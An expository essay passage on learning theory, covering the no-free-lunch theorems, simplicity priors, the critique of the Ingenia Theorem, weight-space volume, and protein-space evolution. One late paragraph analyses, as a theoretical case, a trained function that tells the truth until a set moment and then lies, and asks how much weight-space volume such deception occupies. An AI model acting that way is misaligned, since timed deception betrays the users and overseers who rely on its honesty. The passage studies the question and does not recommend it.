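Three learners make different guesses about the target, all of which fit the five known rows. Learner A guesses that the target outputs whichever value most of the inputs have, and predicts 1, 1, 1 for the missing rows. Learner B guesses that the target is "$x_2$ and $x_3$", and predicts 0, 0, 1. Learner C guesses that the target outputs 1 only for 011, and predicts 0, 0, 0. The table shows how many predictions each learner gets right for each way of filling in the missing rows.

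| True values for 101, 110, 111 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No other learner can do better, because each missing row has the value 1 in four of the completions and 0 in the other four, so either guess is right half the time.

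Wolpert (1996) proved the general result in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. With yes/no targets and no noise, every function that fits the examples has a counterpart that differs from it only on one given unseen input, and so fits them too. The learner makes the same guess on that input for both functions, which is right for one and wrong for the other. If all functions are equally likely, the learner's expected accuracy on unseen inputs is therefore 50%. More examples don't change this, so a learner that has seen 999,999 rows of a million-row table still has an even chance of guessing the last one correctly.

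In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar result about search. They considered methods that test candidates one at a time and never repeat one. Averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates, all such methods are equally good at finding a high score, including one that deliberately heads for lower scores. So the premise that no search beats blind trial is correct if every assignment of scores is equally likely.

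Both theorems depend on that condition, and with even a little knowledge of the target, the learners' average scores are no longer equal. Suppose a single threshold unit produced the three-input table. Input 011 gives 1 while 001 and 010 give 0, so the weights on $x_2$ and $x_3$ must both be positive, and switching either input on can never change the output from 1 to 0. That rules out the completions (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). If the other five completions are equally likely, B averages 2 correct out of 3, A 1.6 and C 1.4.

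The assumption that all targets are equally likely is a strong one. So few functions have a description much shorter than their table that a target chosen this way almost certainly has no pattern worth learning. The theorem applies to people as well as machines. People do learn to add from examples, but under this assumption they could not, because after any number of correct sums, every answer to the next one would still be equally likely.

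### Giving simple targets more weight

A *prior* is the probability that a learner gives each target before seeing any examples. A learner can weight targets unequally by giving a weight of $2^{-L}$ to each description that is $L$ bits long. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

The learner then predicts each answer by a weighted vote among all the descriptions that fit the examples so far. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong side, and the learner discards those descriptions. After $M$ mistakes, at most $2^{-M}$ of the weight is left. The target's own description is never wrong, so its weight of $2^{-L}$ must still be there. Hence

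$$2^{-L} \le 2^{-M}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad M \le L.$$

This learner makes at most 100 mistakes on a target with a 100-bit description, even if the target's table has $2^{1000}$ rows and the inputs arrive in the worst possible order.

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) propose a preference for simplicity as a single bias that suits every structured problem. They argue against the view, often drawn from the no-free-lunch theorems, that every problem needs its own specialised learner.

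A sceptic can object that this prior assumes the world has patterns, which is what the learner was supposed to find out. That has to be settled by evidence rather than by a theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested it using compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*. A network that predicts a dataset's labels well can also compress them, and random labels almost never compress by many bits once we count the bits that describe the network. They found that networks designed for images could compress datasets from seemingly unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models favoured simple sequences. This is good evidence that real data and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity, though it doesn't prove that the bias is strong enough for any particular task.

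The weighted vote is also impractical to compute. There are about $2^{101}$ descriptions of 100 bits or fewer, far too many to consult, and if the descriptions are programs, no general method can tell which will finish running. So a target with a short description can be learnable from few examples but still require an enormous search.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no search for a system with human-like behaviour can succeed in a practical amount of time. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

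They illustrate the difficulty with the count that Gyges criticises, about $10^{270}$ situations in a fifteen-minute conversation. This is close to $2^{900}$, or one yes/no choice per second. The count rules out memorising every situation, but a learner may need very few examples. Suppose each situation is a string of 900 bits and the right response is to repeat one particular bit, whose position the learner doesn't know. There are $2^{900}$ situations but only 900 possible rules. Each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong rule survives is below 1 in 1,000.

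The same reasoning covers much more complicated rules. Suppose some program of at most $K$ bits gives the right yes/no answer in every situation. A program that errs in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of situations passes $m$ random examples with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are fewer than $2^{K+1}$ programs of this size, so

$$\Pr(\text{some bad program passes every example}) < 2^{K+1}e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

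This becomes tiny once $m$ is a little larger than $K\ln 2/\varepsilon$. For a program of a trillion 16-bit weights and an error rate of 1%, that is about $1.1\times10^{15}$ examples. The number is large, but it depends on the program's length, not on the number of situations. After that many examples, any program of the permitted size that fits them all will almost certainly have an error rate of at most 1%, so the remaining difficulty is finding one.

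The proof by van Rooij and colleagues concerns this difficulty, and the $10^{270}$ plays no part in it. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, without errors or bias, and can use any training method that anyone will ever invent. Each situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits. Out of a set $B$ of possible behaviours, people might display those in a smaller set $B_s$. Dr. Ingenia must find a program $A$ of at most $K$ bits that satisfies

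$$\Pr[A(s)\in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n),$$

where situations occur as often as they do in the examples.

The fraction on the right is the success rate of a random guess. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ can be very small, provided it shrinks no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Dr. Ingenia needs only a similarly small probability of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that cognition is a form of computation, so a human-like program exists.

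They call this task AI-by-Learning. Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that no method can solve it in polynomial time, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They argue that the real engineering problem must be even harder, because they make the task so easy in other respects.

### How the reduction works

The proof is a *reduction*, which shows that a fast method for one problem would yield a fast method for another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw random inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and must determine whether some fast program of at most $k$ bits gives the right label every time, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a vanishingly small margin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

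Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Hirahara that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart that the problem sounds easy. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes many scheduling and routing problems. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most specialists believe that none exists. The Ingenia Theorem also depends on this belief, which is still unproven.

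Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning that, when a perfect program exists, has a 1% chance of finding a program that is right 51% of the time. A solver could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours. If a perfect program exists, 500 runs have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one program that is right 51% of the time. The solver then tests all 500 programs on 400,000 fresh examples each, which is enough to tell 51% from 50% reliably. If one passes, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is almost certainly no program that beats chance. This takes 200 million quick tests, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

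This argument is much stronger than one based on the number of situations, because it applies even when a modest number of examples would identify a good program. It rules out any fast method that works for every possible source of examples.

### Whether human behaviour is a hard case

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the proof uses one symbol for two different sources of examples. When van Rooij and colleagues describe AI-by-Learning, the examples come from human behaviour, but in the reduction they come from whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Van Rooij and colleagues say that this problem has "no special connection to human cognition". A method could therefore learn human behaviour well but fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver couldn't then use the method for Perfect-vs-Chance,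 and no contradiction would follow.

The proof does work if the method has to succeed on any source of examples, and the appendix to the 2024 paper requires this. But then, as Guerzhoy points out, the theorem is about learning arbitrary functions, and researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions can't be learned efficiently. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

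He also applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train image classifiers. If we replace human-like AI in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", every step remains the same. The proof would then show that nobody can train a network to classify the photographs, but Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained one in 2012.

The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow, but the file size of photographs gives no reason to think they are small enough to escape it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, takes about 1.2 million bits, compared with about 900 in the conversation example. Van Rooij and colleagues measure only the relevant information in a situation, which for a photograph may be much less than its file size. To exempt photographs on that basis, they would have to show that the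 relevant information in a conversation is greater, or harder to learn from, and the proof doesn't address this.

One possible repair is to point out that people can carry out algorithms by hand, so human behaviour may include examples that no learner could predict. Guerzhoy mentions a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key. Nobody can learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, but he finds this test unnatural because the training data leave out what the person was using. Learning may become easier if the data also include the person's written working. He adds that the complicated algorithms people carry out probably already exist as computer code, which could also be among a learner's examples.

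The theorem's low standard gives the repair another weakness. If encryption made up 1% of human behaviour, a learner could fail at all of it and still do far better than chance overall. The unpredictable cases would have to dominate what people do to make AI-by-Learning hard.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human-like AI is achievable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable, and he thinks engineers may never find a suitable inductive bias (the preferences that lead a learner to choose one function over another that fits equally well). He also leaves open the possibility of a valid hardness proof, which would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for learners whose biases happen to suit human behaviour.

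Children are evidence that at least one such learner exists. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain is a method that takes in examples of human behaviour and, within about twenty years, produces more of it. The child starts with biases that evolution supplied and engineers may not know how to copy, but the theorem is supposed to cover every possible method, including that one. The theorem could still be true for situations of ever-increasing size, but neither children nor a human-level machine would have to face those.

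Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the theorem to existing systems. They argue that because engineers built these systems in a feasible amount of time, the systems must fall short of even the theorem's low standard and will be wrong in exponentially many situations. This criticism is weaker than it sounds. If there are $2^{900}$ equally likely situations, a system that errs in one in a billion of them is wrong in about $2^{870}$, yet a user would hardly ever see a mistake. For 900-bit situations, a margin of $1/n^2$ would require the probability of a human-like response to exceed chance by only about one in 810,000, and current chatbots give human-like replies far more often than this requires.

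They cite experiments in which networks differ from people in vision, speech and language. Those experiments are evidence about the systems tested, whether or not the theorem holds. But the theorem can't be used to predict such failures without a proof that human behaviour is a hard case, and that proof is missing. Their argument against building a mind one capacity at a time depends on the same missing proof. They reason that if engineers could model the parts and combine them efficiently, the engineers would have an efficient method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

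Two of the original authors, van Rooij and Guest, restated the result in a journal for psychologists. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. They don't respond to Guerzhoy's objection in the main text, but they add a separate argument from the record of cognitive science. Researchers who analyse existing models of capacities such as reasoning and planning find that the models either cover a narrow range of situations or need impractical amounts of computation. This is a reason to doubt those models, but it can't show that every future model will fail.

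The Ingenia Theorem refutes the belief that a fast enough general learner can master any target that has a workable program. Anyone who predicts that training will produce human-like AI must therefore rely on something about human behaviour or the training method, which was already true for Valiant's reasons.

### Domains that keep changing

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach an even stronger conclusion without counting arguments or complexity theory. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they defend the thesis of their earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, is mathematically impossible. They argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence or of the world in which people use it.

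The formal part of their case concerns *ergodic* processes, in which the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because $(1.5+0.6)/2 = 1.05$. But a single player who wins half the rounds loses about 5% a round, because $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, while a typical player has about 0.5% of the starting amount left. A few extremely lucky players account for the difference.

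Machine learning normally assumes that a system will be used in situations drawn from the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if the world keeps changing in ways that past data don't reveal, good results in training don't guarantee good results later. They say the universal approximation theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it covers a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas natural environments are open and shifting and may have no stable function to approximate. They are right about the theorem's conditions, and adding more weights doesn't change them.

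But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make good performance impossible. A rule learned in one range can still hold outside it. For example, Jelassi and colleagues' best transformer copied strings far longer than any in its training. A process also doesn't have to be ergodic for someone to learn it. An observer of Peters's gamble would soon discover the two multipliers and their odds, and could then calculate any player's prospects. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is simpler than the systems they have in mind, which they believe lack recurrent patterns. So their argument depends more on that belief than on non-ergodicity.

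If the world had no recurrent patterns, people would struggle too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. They accept that the brain does this as a physical system, but argue that simulating it would require the right equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody could measure. That is a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain, but it is less clear why an engineer who wants a machine with similar abilities would need to copy one.

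Rapaport (2023) made this point against the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. He thinks AGI has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability, and that an imperfect model may be enough for that. Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars have the reliability that only a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it either, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

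He also distinguishes two meanings of the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled: that no known mathematics can model them, or that no mathematics ever could. The book's conclusion needs the second meaning, but Rapaport finds support only for the first, in phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model". Alan Turing proved that it is impossible for a program to decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem), by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, and instead cite the doubts of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary mathematics will ever exist. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have had similar doubts about what calculus later achieved.

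The 2026 paper narrows this disagreement without ending it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that partial models of complex systems can work, as with language models' mostly correct grammar, but maintain that no model can capture the brain's behaviour as a whole. They write that they "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics that would be needed. That is a judgement about human mathematicians, so Rapaport's distinction still applies. His criticism shows that the impossibility is unproven, but it does not show how to build such a machine.

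Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, and 59.4% of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited had serious flaws. Memorised solutions make a model look more capable than it is, but some of the flawed problems had tests that reject correct answers, which makes it look less capable. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't show that an ability is missing.

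Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens "absent from their training material", which better tests could check. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because most long messages that people type have never appeared in any training set, and language models answer many of them sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences of a new kind. To test that, they would need to say in advance how different a sequence must be from the training data.

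## How much of weight space each function occupies

In a network with randomly drawn weights, some functions turn up far more often than others because more weight settings compute them. A function's *volume* is the share of weight space occupied by the settings that compute it. The no-free-lunch theorems treat every function as equally likely. Counting each function once in this way ignores volume, so it gives the wrong odds even for an untrained network.

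Suppose we treat a network's weights as a program file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. One program that fits the training data is a half-megabyte lookup table. The computer ignores the other 4 million bits, as it ignores comments in code, so they can take any value and the file has $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ versions. Another program that fits the data uses a one-kilobyte rule, which leaves 7,992,000 bits free and allows $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ versions. If we count each program once, the two are equally likely. But someone who draws files at random and keeps the first that fits the data is $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$ times as likely to get the rule as the table.

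Some of a network's weights can be irrelevant to the function it computes, like comments in a program. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function.

### Volumes in a threshold unit

For the threshold unit with two inputs, we can calculate the volumes exactly. We draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The settings that compute a given function form a wedge with its point at the origin, bounded by planes such as $w_1+b=0$. The function's volume is the share of the surface of a sphere centred on the origin that falls inside the wedge. The table also gives the volumes for a unit without $b$.

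| Function | Volume with $b$ | Volume without $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 27.7% | 25% |
| Always 1 | 27.7% | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| OR | 4.2% | 25% |
| "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| AND | 1.5% | 0 |

The two functions that ignore their inputs together take up 55% of weight space, and each has about 19 times the volume of AND. If all 14 computable functions took up equal shares, each would have 7.1%. Removing $b$ changes the figures a lot, because the input 00 then always gives 0.

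Mingard and colleagues prove that in a threshold unit without the bias $b$, every possible number of ones in the function's truth table is equally likely, provided the distribution of weights is symmetric. With two inputs, the table can contain zero, one, two or three ones, each with probability 25%. With seven inputs, there are 128 possible numbers of ones. "Always 0" is the only function with no ones, so its volume is 1/128, equal to the combined volume of all the functions with 64 ones that the unit can compute.

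Complex functions tend to occupy less volume in weight space, perhaps because they typically place more conditions on the weights. But more conditions don't always mean less volume. In the two-input unit with $b$, "always 1" requires four inequalities and AND requires three, yet "always 1" has far more volume.

### A network with seven inputs

Volumes can differ much more in networks with hidden layers. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network of about 2,000 weights, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. They checked that it can compute almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions, then drew between 10 million and 10 billion weight settings from several distributions and counted how often each function appeared.

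If all the functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10 billion draws would be about 1 in $7\times10^{18}$. In fact, some functions appeared over and over, and the frequencies covered as wide a range as the sample could reveal. A simple formula with no adjustable numbers fitted them well. It gives the function ranked $r$ by frequency a probability of

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}.$$

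The most common function then appears in about 1.1% of draws, and the millionth most common in about 1 draw in 89 million. If the formula holds all the way to the least common function, volumes vary by 39 orders of magnitude, but even 10 billion draws can only test the top of the ranking.

The formula also implies that the million most common functions occupy only about 16% of the volume, and that it takes the $10^{19}$ most common to fill half. So a random network may well compute a complicated function, but it is extremely unlikely to compute any particular one.

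The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a string keeps repeating earlier pieces of itself. They explain the pattern with a bound from information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+c},$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the description length of $f$, while $a$ and $c$ depend on the network but not on $f$.

A function that occupies a large volume of weight space must have a short description. The reasoning resembles the earlier argument that if one setting in $2^{100}$ has a behaviour, about 100 bits and a short program are enough to specify it.

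A simple function need not occupy much of weight space. XOR has a very short description, but its volume in the weight space of a single threshold unit is zero. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't prove that a network favours some functions over others. It implies only that any such bias would be towards simple functions. The evidence that networks do have this *simplicity bias* comes from sampling. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that ReLU networks show it for a wide range of weight distributions.

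Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on targets of varying complexity. It made more errors on unseen inputs when the target was more complex, and it did badly on random targets, as expected of a learner with this bias.

### Learning by guessing weights

Volume is not the only influence on a trained network, because training may favour some settings over others that fit the data equally well. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate the two influences. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions of weight space that both fit the training data, where $A$ performs well on new inputs and $B$ performs badly. Then

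$$\frac{\Pr(\text{training ends in }A)}{\Pr(\text{training ends in }B)} = \frac{V(A)}{V(B)}\times\frac{D(A)}{D(B)}.$$

Here $V$ is a region's volume under the distribution of starting weights, and $D$ is the average factor by which training multiplies the probability of the settings in it. If good settings make up 1% of those that fit the training data, but training favours each of them over the rest by a factor of 1,000, training ends in a good one about 91% of the time. According to the *volume hypothesis*, good settings already have most of the volume, so training doesn't need to favour them much.

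One way to test the hypothesis is to leave out training altogether and draw weights at random until a setting fits the data, a method known as guess and check. In principle, this can work with few examples. Suppose each draw finds the target with probability $p$. As with the short programs in the AI-by-Learning problem, a setting that errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs rarely fits $m$ random examples, so the chance that the first setting to fit is a bad one is at most

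$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon m}}{p}.$$

Suppose the target function occupies a fraction $p=2^{-100}$ of weight space, and weights are drawn at random until a setting fits every training example. With about 7,400 random examples, the chance that this setting has an error rate above $\varepsilon=1\%$ on new inputs is below 1%, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion. But finding a setting that fits could take about $2^{100}$ draws.

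The argument needs target functions that occupy enough of weight space, and some provably do. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) shows that random networks that fit the data also do well on new inputs if a narrow network could have produced the labels. A wide network can compute the same function as the narrow one with a few of its units and cancel the output of the rest, which leaves many weights free to vary. Harel and colleagues extend the result to binary-weight networks trained on labels that contain random mistakes. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a typical network that fits them all disagrees with about 18% of equally noisy new labels. The lowest possible rate is 10%, and random guessing would give 50%.

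Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried guess and check on real images. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network fit all its training images. The task was to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit or two kinds of photograph after seeing between 2 and 32 training images. Some weight settings fit all the training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet they report that the randomly drawn networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps.

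In that comparison, Chiang and colleagues included only networks with similar scores on a scaled version of the training error measure, and they acknowledge that gradient descent would otherwise have done much better. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found a problem with the starting weights. Scaling up all the weights in a layer doesn't change which answer LeNet gives, but it makes the network's outputs more extreme. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are so large that the measured error almost vanishes as soon as the answers are right. Gradient descent then practically stops, even if a slight change to an image would still flip the answer.

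Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, using 2,000 networks for each method. Average accuracy on new images was 82.8% for guess and check, 83.6% for gradient descent from the large starting weights, and 96.3% for gradient descent from starting weights of the usual size. Volume alone therefore raised accuracy from 50%, the level of a coin toss, to about 83%, and gradient descent from the usual starting weights removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors. Gradient descent also improved almost all the networks found by guess and check when it started from them, although they already fitted the training images perfectly.

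Peleg and Hein also separated the effects of training and architecture by changing the network's shape. Widening the layers made gradient descent more accurate but made little difference to guess and check, so they attribute that improvement to training. Adding layers made guess and check worse and gradient descent either worse or no better, which they attribute to the architecture. These patterns may not hold generally, since *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified learning problem, guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth.

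### More training data

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. If random settings labelled images by coin toss, about one in 4.3 billion would fit 32 images, and each further image would double the number of draws needed. Experiments with so few images may also understate the role of volume. Yang and colleagues used much more data, estimating volumes with simulation methods from physics, and found that in many models the typical setting that fits the data performs at least about as well as one found by gradient descent.

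*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) investigated the range between these experiments, using networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. A program moved through the possible settings of the weights by flipping a few at a time, increasingly avoiding combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. How strongly it had to avoid each combination to visit them all equally often shows how many settings produce that combination. The longest runs took nearly four weeks.

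The table gives results for the smallest network on ten kinds of handwritten digit and ten kinds of clothing. The "random" columns show the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit every training image.

| Training images | Digits, random (%) | Digits, gradient descent (%) | Clothing, random (%) | Clothing, gradient descent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
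| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

As the training set grew, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. It didn't shrink at every step in every network, and with 600 images gradient descent still led by more than 5 points in every network. The trend helps explain why the earlier experiments disagreed, but it doesn't show that the lead would disappear with more data.

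Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured how the size of the regions around trained networks changes with the amount of data. They found that some regions where networks do well on new inputs are so small that training on little data is unlikely to reach them. With more data, these regions become large relative to the others. This would explain why the random settings in the table improve so much, since each extra image rules out some of the settings that do badly.

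### The volume around a trained network

The volume hypothesis compares settings that fit the data only with one another, so a trained network could still have a tiny volume in absolute terms. Estimates by Scherlis and Belrose suggest that it has almost none. They started at a network's trained weights and moved in a random direction until the network's outputs differed from the original's by more than a small fixed amount. They repeated this in many directions to estimate the size of the region in which the network behaves almost identically.

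Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, has a region around its trained weights where it computes nearly the same function. The chance of landing in that region with randomly drawn weights is estimated at about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The true chance may be much higher, because the estimate measures the region along random directions, which usually miss those in which it extends furthest. The estimate also leaves out settings outside the region that compute the same function. Even so, ordinary training produced a network that nobody could find by guessing, so a tiny volume is no evidence that a network can't be built.

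Scherlis and Belrose also compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and trained the other to fit the same images while doing badly on a separate set. The second version did worse on new images and ended up with a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, though it had the larger volume for much of training. They describe their results as broadly consistent with the hypothesis but doubt its strongest form, in which training picks among the weight settings that fit the data with probability exactly proportional to their volume.

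Some direct evidence supports a weaker version of that claim. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes training between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, then counting how often each set of answers to the test inputs appeared. The results suggest that gradient descent finds each function roughly as often as random drawing would from the weight settings that fit the training data. Peleg and Hein object that the estimates for random drawing assume infinitely wide networks.

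### Large volume and wanted behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from networks far smaller than current language models, and the volumes depend on how the weights are drawn. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that in deep networks with smooth S-shaped activation functions, simplicity bias starts to disappear when the weights vary too widely. Pakman and colleagues note that weakening the bias in this way also makes networks worse on new inputs. Post-training of a language model starts from its pre-trained weights, so volumes measured over random starting weights are of little use for predicting what post-training will change.

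A large volume doesn't make a function useful. "Always 0", for example, has a large volume in the threshold unit but is useless for nearly every purpose. Chiang and colleagues suggest that volume may also explain why tiny changes to a picture can make image classifiers give the wrong answer. They show two ways of dividing the same data, and the one more sensitive to small changes has more than 10,000 times the volume of the other.

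Training data can't separate rules that agree on every training example, though it can rule out "always 0". Suppose two rules in the one-megabyte file fit all the data, and the wanted one takes 20 more bits to write. The unwanted rule has about a million times as many versions, so a random draw will almost always pick it over the wanted one. If the wanted rule is 20 bits shorter, it has the same advantage.

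Arvan's function that tells the truth until a set moment and then lies needs extra bits to specify the moment, about 20 if there are a million possible moments. Each version therefore has about a millionth of the volume it would have if no moment had to be specified, but the million versions together make up for that loss. How their combined volume compares with that of the truthful function therefore depends mainly on how many bits it takes to add an instruction to start lying at all, which none of these experiments measures. The same comparison matters in disputes about the goals training produces.

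## What gradient training can and cannot find

Ordinary training produced Pythia 31M, although the region around its weights is far too small to hit by drawing weights at random. Training can reach such a small region because it builds on partial successes. Biologists argued over the same point more than fifty years ago, after one of them suggested that useful genes are too rare for evolution to find.

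### Proteins linked by single changes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, mostly of 20 kinds in living things, and a gene is the stretch of DNA that specifies their order. In *Natural Selection and the Complexity of the Gene*, Salisbury (1969) argued that natural selection conflicts with the idea that each gene is unique. Maynard Smith (1970) summarises the calculation in *Natural Selection and the Concept of a Protein Space*: there are vastly more possible amino-acid sequences than proteins that could have existed since life began, so a random mutation has almost no chance of producing a useful protein, and natural selection has nothing to select.

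DNA has four letters, which allows $4^{1000}$, or about $10^{602}$, sequences of 1,000 letters. Most of the improbability comes from assuming that only one of them would work. According to *Bad Science, Worse Philosophy* (Carrier, 2000), Salisbury acknowledged that his odds depended on this assumption. He also thought it fairly likely that a self-copying molecule of 141 letters could have formed somewhere in the universe by chance.

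Maynard Smith accepted that the space of sequences is enormous and asked how the working ones are arranged. He compared evolution to a game in which the player turns one word into another by changing a letter at a time, and every step must be a word:

WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

Most four-letter strings are nonsense, but a player who changes one letter at a time and must make a real word at each step never has to search through them. Evolution has to follow a similar rule, because selection usually removes a protein that doesn't work before a second mutation can repair it.

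Suppose a working protein has $N$ neighbours, each one mutation away, and a fraction $f$ of them work at least as well in some environment. Maynard Smith's condition for working proteins to form a connected network is

$$fN > 1.$$

A protein of 100 amino acids has $100\times19 = 1{,}900$ neighbours that differ in one amino acid, and under the genetic code, a single mutation can reach about 1,000 of them. For evolution to move from one working protein to another by single mutations, about one in 1,000 of these neighbours has to work. The share of working proteins among all $20^{100}$ sequences can be far lower, because a neighbour of a working protein is much more likely to work than a random sequence.

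The condition doesn't make every useful protein reachable. Maynard Smith gives the example of ALSO and ALTO, which are one letter apart but cut off from all other words. Most eight-letter words form small isolated groups like this. He left open what fraction of useful proteins evolution can't reach, and he treated the origin of the first proteins as a separate problem.

In *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2024) looked for ways to change one real protein into another step by step. They used a language model trained on protein sequences to estimate whether each intermediate would work. Two related enzymes differed at 163 positions. When a program made the changes in random order, the intermediates scored worse than either enzyme, but a search for good routes found ten paths that avoided this drop. Between two enzymes with different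 folded shapes, even the search had to go through intermediates with poor scores. The scores are only predictions, and Kantroo and colleagues think some steps on their paths probably wouldn't work in reality.

Protein engineers already rely on local improvement. There are about $10^{390}$ possible sequences of 300 amino acids, but *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* explains that engineers can start with a protein that does the desired job weakly and improve it through small changes.

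### Keeping partial matches

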